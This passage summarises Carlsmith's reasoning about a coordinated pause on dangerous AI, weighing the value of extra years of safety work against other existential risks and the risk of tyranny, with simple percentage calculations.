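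Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, mainly by controlling computing power and without policing research very heavily. He considers those years the most valuable for safety work. Assuming a 0.1% yearly risk of other existential catastrophes, he reasons that a longer pause is worthwhile if each extra year lowers the risk from AI by somewhat more than that. He also warns that a pause could let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones. He doubts that anyone can safely ignore permanent authoritarianism, but he doesn't say whether it or misaligned AI should be the higher priority.

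The risk of tyranny during a short pause would probably be much lower than the 4% in the example. But if people then built AGI, the total risk would also include the risk of tyranny from building it. Developers might reduce that later risk during the pause, for instance by training AI systems to refuse to help with coups. If a few years of such work cut it from 2% to 1%, the total chance of tyranny would be lower than if people had built AGI at once, as long as the pause itself added less than one percentage point.
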